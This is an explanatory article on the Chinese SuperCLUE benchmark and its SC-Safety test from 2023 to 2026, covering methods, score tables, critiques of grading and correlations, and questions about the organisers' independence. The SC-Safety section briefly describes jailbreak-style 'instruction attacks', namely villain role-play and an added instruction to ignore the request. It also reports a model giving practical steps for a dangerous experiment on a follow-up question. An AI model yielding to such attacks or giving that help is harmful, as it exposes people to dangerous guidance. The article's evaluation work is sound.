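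## SuperCLUE and its safety test, 2023 to 2026

The CLUE community launched SuperCLUE on 9 May 2023, after models from Tencent and Alibaba had passed the human score on CLUE, as the South China Morning Post reported. Within two days, the team had more than 20 applications from developers who wanted their models tested.

### The first ranking

CLUE (2023) explained the test in a post of 11 May, which Jeffrey Ding translated for ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI. The test covered ten basic abilities, such as conversation, calculation and coding; ten specific to Chinese, such as idioms and classical poetry; and more than 50 school, university and professional subjects. Although the models were chatbots, every question was multiple choice. If a model wrote a sentence instead of a letter, software tried to match the sentence to an option and marked the answer wrong if it couldn't.

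One sample question asks which of four sentences misuses an idiom. The answer is the one that describes two classmates as 相敬如宾, or "treating each other with the respect due to a guest". The literal meaning fits, but Chinese speakers use the phrase for married couples. A test translated from English would be unlikely to include such a question.

GPT-4 came first, nearly 10 points ahead of OpenAI's older gpt-3.5-turbo. The best Chinese model was iFLYTEK's SparkDesk, 23 points behind GPT-4. Vicuna-13B, an open model with a good reputation abroad, finished near the bottom, 20 points behind SparkDesk. People scored 98% on the basic abilities and 95% on the Chinese ones, and beat GPT-4 by 30 points in calculation.

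The team admitted that its question sets for the basic and Chinese abilities were small and that the format might be poorly suited to subjective, open-ended questions.

### Does multiple choice predict what users prefer?

Two months later, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SuperCLUE*, examined that second weakness. They called user preference the most critical criterion for judging a model in real use, and compared three ways of measuring quality:

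- **User votes.** On a website called LangYa Leaderboard, people typed a request, read replies from two unnamed models and chose the better one. The team collected about 9,900 votes from 15 May. A model's score was the share of its contests that it won or tied.
- **Open questions.** The team wrote 600 questions in ten categories based on what users asked about. Half were multi-turn questions, in which a follow-up builds on the first exchange. GPT-4 compared each reply with ChatGPT's and picked a winner or declared a tie.
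- **Multiple-choice questions.** GPT-3.5 turned the single open questions into four-option ones, and people corrected them.

Using the same questions in both formats was a good idea, because a difference in scores could not then come from a difference in subject. These are the results for GPT-4 and the seven models that users voted on, in percent:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open, single | Open, follow-up | User votes |
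|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.7 | 94.5 | 94.9 | not included |
| Claude-instant-v1 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 86.0 |
| MiniMax | 60.7 | 65.3 | 47.3 | 86.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 85.6 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.2 | 51.2 | 30.1 | 82.8 |
| Ziya-13B | 56.7 | 29.1 | 14.1 | 72.5 |
| MOSS | 41.0 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 69.0 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.7 | 17.2 | 6.6 | 80.2 |

Multiple choice barely separated the Chinese models. Seven of the eight in the full study scored between 55% and 61% on it, while their scores on single open questions ranged from 29% to 65%. The gap between Ziya and MiniMax was 4 points on multiple choice and 36 on open questions.

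The evidence on user preference is more limited. Xu and colleagues reported that scores correlated with the user votes at 0.80 for multiple choice, 0.87 for single open questions and 0.90 for follow-ups, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Only the follow-up figure was statistically significant. A roughly equal mix of multiple choice and follow-ups reached 0.94, and the team recommended using both.

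These figures match the paper's table only if the calculation uses the five Chinese models, without Claude and RWKV. With all seven, the correlations drop to about 0.40, 0.72 and 0.69. Most of the change comes from RWKV, which did worse than random guessing on multiple choice but won or tied four-fifths of its contests. With all seven models included, multiple choice looks like an even worse guide to what users want, but follow-ups no longer have an advantage over single questions. The 0.94 also makes the fit look better than it is, because the team picked the mix that best fitted those same five models.

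The paper's case for using GPT-4 as a judge has a similar weakness. The "high agreement of 80%" it reports between GPT-4 and human raters is a correlation between average win rates, not the share of replies on which they agreed. GPT-4 also judged its own replies, and users never voted on them, so the study has no human check on GPT-4's large lead on open questions.

### SC-Safety

SuperCLUE released a safety test based on follow-up questions in September 2023, seven months after ChatYuan's suspension. Xu, Kangkang Zhao, Lei Zhu and Hang Xue published the method in October in *SC-Safety* (2023). They cited China's new rules on generative AI as one reason for the work. They also thought existing Chinese safety tests were too easy, since most models scored over 95%, and too narrow, since the tests used single questions or multiple choice.

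Multiple-choice questions alone can miss unsafe behaviour, because a model can recognise the responsible option in a list and still give harmful help when asked directly. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives an acceptable answer to a multiple-choice question about a dangerous experiment, then gives practical steps when the user asks how to carry out a version of it.

To make the questions hard, the team tried each one on a model and added it to the test if the reply was unsafe. If the reply was safe, they rewrote the question and tried again until the model failed or they gave up. The scores therefore don't show how often a model gives unsafe replies in ordinary use. They may also be biased against the models the team used for this step, which the paper does not name.

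The test has 4,912 questions according to the paper's abstract, but 4,912 pairs of questions according to its body. The abstract's figure is more likely to be right, because the paper lists 80 to 120 pairs in each of "20+" categories, which fits a total of 2,456 pairs, or 4,912 separate questions.

#### What counts as safe

The categories fall into three groups. "Traditional safety" covers privacy, crime, physical harm and immoral conduct. "Responsible AI" covers respect for the law, social problems, mental health and close relationships. "Instruction attacks" are attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, for example by asking it to play a villain or by adding an instruction to ignore the original request.

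Some of the test reflects Chinese concerns about content. The "social harmony" questions cover subjects such as unemployment and inequality, and are meant to draw out "negative or destructive" replies. ChatYuan's gloomy answer about the Chinese economy might well have lost points here. A severely illegal or "sensitive" reply scores zero even if it comes with a warning, but the paper doesn't define "sensitive", so it is unclear how far the test also measures political compliance.

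SC-Safety tests only what a model writes in a short conversation. None of the categories the paper describes covers a model that takes harmful actions with software tools, deceives its developers or tries to gain power. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, did include "appeal for power" in its first safety test in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*.

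#### Grading and scores

The team trained AI models to grade each reply. A risky reply got 0 points, a safe but unhelpful one, such as a plain refusal, got 1, and a safe and informative one got 2. This discourages developers from making a model refuse everything, but it makes the totals hard to interpret. If 100 means full marks on every reply, a model that refused every question would score 50. GPT-4 lost 12.6 points, which could mean that it gave risky answers to about one question in eight or refused about one in four.

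| Model | Developer | Overall | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 87.4 | 88.8 | 86.1 |
| Xinghuo 4.0 (SparkDesk) | iFLYTEK | 85.0 | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | 83.8 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Wenxin (Ernie) | Baidu | 81.2 | 83.4 | 79.1 |
| ChatGLM2-pro | Zhipu, Tsinghua | 79.8 | 78.1 | 81.6 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | Zhipu, Tsinghua | 79.4 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan | 78.8 | 79.3 | 78.3 |
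| Qwen-7B | Alibaba | 78.6 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| OpenBuddy-Llama2-70B | OpenBuddy | 78.2 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | Meta | 77.5 | 83.0 | 72.0 |
| 360 S2_V94 | 360 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 74.7 |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B | Yiming Cui | 75.4 | 75.5 | 75.3 |
| MiniMax-abab-5.5 | MiniMax | 71.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

(The paper prints 88.36 as Xinghuo's follow-up score. That must be a slip for 84.36, the only figure that fits its overall score and the drop listed beside it.)

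Llama-2 ranked fifth on the first questions and last on the follow-ups, which is the best evidence for including follow-up questions. Most models' scores changed much less, though. Seven moved by less than 2 points, and three improved.

Xu and colleagues concluded that Chinese models were about as safe as GPT-3.5-turbo, perhaps because they understood Chinese rules and ethics better. Xinghuo beat GPT-3.5-turbo by a point and Wenxin came within three, but the other Chinese models were at least four points behind. GPT-3.5-turbo beat all the Chinese models on traditional safety. The study also has no way of testing the explanation about rules and ethics.

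The finding that closed models, which run only on a developer's own service, are safer than downloadable ones holds on average, with scores of 80.8 and 78.0. But the lowest-scoring model in the table, MiniMax, is closed. Its developer's chatbot had topped the user votes in July. The versions may differ, but the contrast suggests that user preference can't replace a safety test.

The six models from fifth to tenth place are only 2.3 points apart, and the automatic grading is too unreliable to rank them on so small a difference. To check the grading, the team had three people rate replies from Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B on a three-point scale of risk, then compared their majority rating with the automatic one. The two matched 77% of the time. In 15% of cases, one rating was no risk and the other was serious risk.

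#### Safety drops out of view

SuperCLUE soon turned to other subjects. The CLUE benchmark organisation lists offshoots on GitHub that test AI agents and models for the car industry. In mid-2025 Ding found that SuperCLUE had last added models to the SC-Safety project page in January 2024. Since the launch, SuperCLUE had posted on its website about its other benchmarks at least weekly, but never about SC-Safety. Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word, partly because SuperCLUE had released a separate security benchmark, DSPSafeBench, in December 2024. SuperCLUE built DSPSafeBench with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the benchmark includes attempts to get around a model's restrictions.

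State bodies have since taken on more of the safety testing. CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. SC-Safety could not have detected this, because it grades only the finished reply. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 for a new safety benchmark covering 31 risks.

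### How the ranking works now

By April 2024 the main SuperCLUE test had 2,194 questions. Four AI models, including GPT-4 Turbo, graded the replies of 32 models on a scale of 1 to 5, which was an improvement on relying on GPT-4 alone. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* reports that the team reviewed the grades for 100 random questions by hand and put the graders' average reliability at 93.8%. The team also found that its scores correlated closely with those of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote.

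Companies could now use SuperCLUE scores in their marketing. In 2024 the Chinese company SenseTime announced that its model had overtaken GPT-4 Turbo, by 80.03 points to 79.13.

In the 2026 rankings, models within one point of each other tie, so SenseTime's 0.9-point lead would no longer count as a win. The tasks have changed as well. According to 快科技, a Chinese technology news site, the July 2026 ranking replaced ordinary code-writing with "agentic coding", which is closer to a programmer's real work over many steps. The weights were:

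| Task | Weight |
|---|---|
| Agentic coding | 25% |
| Mathematics | 18% |
| Science | 16% |
| Following precise instructions | 16% |
| Hallucination control (not making things up) | 16% |
| Agent planning | 9% |

Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 beat Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max by 7.37 points on agentic coding, which made up 25% of the overall score and so gave Kimi a 1.84-point advantage. Qwen still finished ahead, 71.48 to 70.68, so it must have outscored Kimi by about 2.6 weighted points on the other five tasks combined. A heavier weight on coding could have reversed the order.

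The November ranking dropped science and agent planning and added very long texts. July's weights therefore no longer apply, and the news reports don't give new ones. The first results covered 19 models, as TechWeb's *最新中文大模型排名出炉！Kimi拿下国内第一，Gemini登顶总榜* (2026) reported on 5 November. SuperCLUE then added two models released that month, Qwen4-Max and Tencent's Hy4, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026), published on 18 November. The leading scores were then:

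| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | Google | 73.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | OpenAI | 71.76 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 61.61 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | 61.46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 61.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 58.95 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI | 50.66 |

Qwen4-Max, Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Hy4 share first place among Chinese models because their scores are within 0.60 points of each other. DeepSeek's model is more than two points behind all three, so it is not part of the tie.

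The rule is sensible but may be too strict. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% on agentic coding, up 15.38 points on their predecessors, which had run out of time on 69.23% and 26.92% of questions, respectively. All four figures are multiples of one twenty-sixth, so the coding test probably has 26 problems, or a small multiple of that. If it has 26 and the five tasks are weighted equally, solving one more problem would add 0.77 points to a model's total.

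Scores from different months are not comparable either. Qwen3.8-Max led the Chinese models in July with 71.48. A September version of the same model scored about 43 in November, when the tasks were different and it kept running out of time. Comparing the 12-point gap between the best foreign and Chinese models in November with the 23-point gap in May 2023 therefore doesn't show that China is catching up.

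### How independent is SuperCLUE?

According to *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* (Cheung, 2024), SuperCLUE calls itself an "independent, 3rd-party" evaluation organisation. That was hard to reconcile with Xu's other job in 2023, when his company, Yuanyu, was still releasing chatbots while he ranked those of its competitors. Kangkang Zhao and probably Hang Xue, who co-wrote both papers, had also worked on ChatYuan. The papers' author lists mention CLUE and, for three people, Westlake University, but not Yuanyu.

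Xu did not use the rankings to promote his own product. No Yuanyu model is among the 11 in the July paper or the 13 in SC-Safety, and the May post names eight of its ten models, none of them Yuanyu's. Leaving out Yuanyu's models avoided the most obvious conflict of interest, but his company still had a stake in how its rivals scored.

Xu also had a link to iFLYTEK, whose model, SparkDesk, was the top Chinese one in the first ranking and in SC-Safety. Yiming Cui, one of his co-authors on CLUE, came from iFLYTEK's joint laboratory. There is no sign that this link helped the company. SparkDesk did worse than MiniMax and Baidu's model on the open questions in July, and Cui's model came second to last in SC-Safety.

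Outsiders have had few ways to check the results. In May 2023 the team said it would publish the questions once that round was over. There is good reason to keep live questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, but everyone then has to trust the people who hold the questions. On SuperCLUE's GitHub page, one user asked in November 2023 how the figures in the paper were converted into leaderboard scores, and another asked in January 2024 for code to run the test. Both requests are still listed as open in a saved copy of CLUE's list.

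The team has responded to doubts about AI grading by publishing its checks against human raters, though it ran those checks itself. Developers could apply to be tested, and Xu and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that they planned to "provide evaluation services". The bigger unknown is whether developers pay for these services and, if so, whether paying customers also appear in the public rankings. No public reply from the team on these possible conflicts of interest has come to light.

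### Xu's role since 2023

It is unclear whether Xu still leads SuperCLUE or which company runs it. In 2024, Ding described the team as university researchers, many from Westlake. The July 2023 paper, however, lists only CLUE as the affiliation for seven of its ten authors, including Xu. The 2026 news reports attribute the rankings to SuperCLUE and don't name the people behind them.

His views on evaluation since ChatYuan are known mainly from the two papers, which he co-wrote, not from talks or interviews. The latest known source that names him is the SC-Safety paper of October 2023, which lists him as first author and a member of the "CLUE team".
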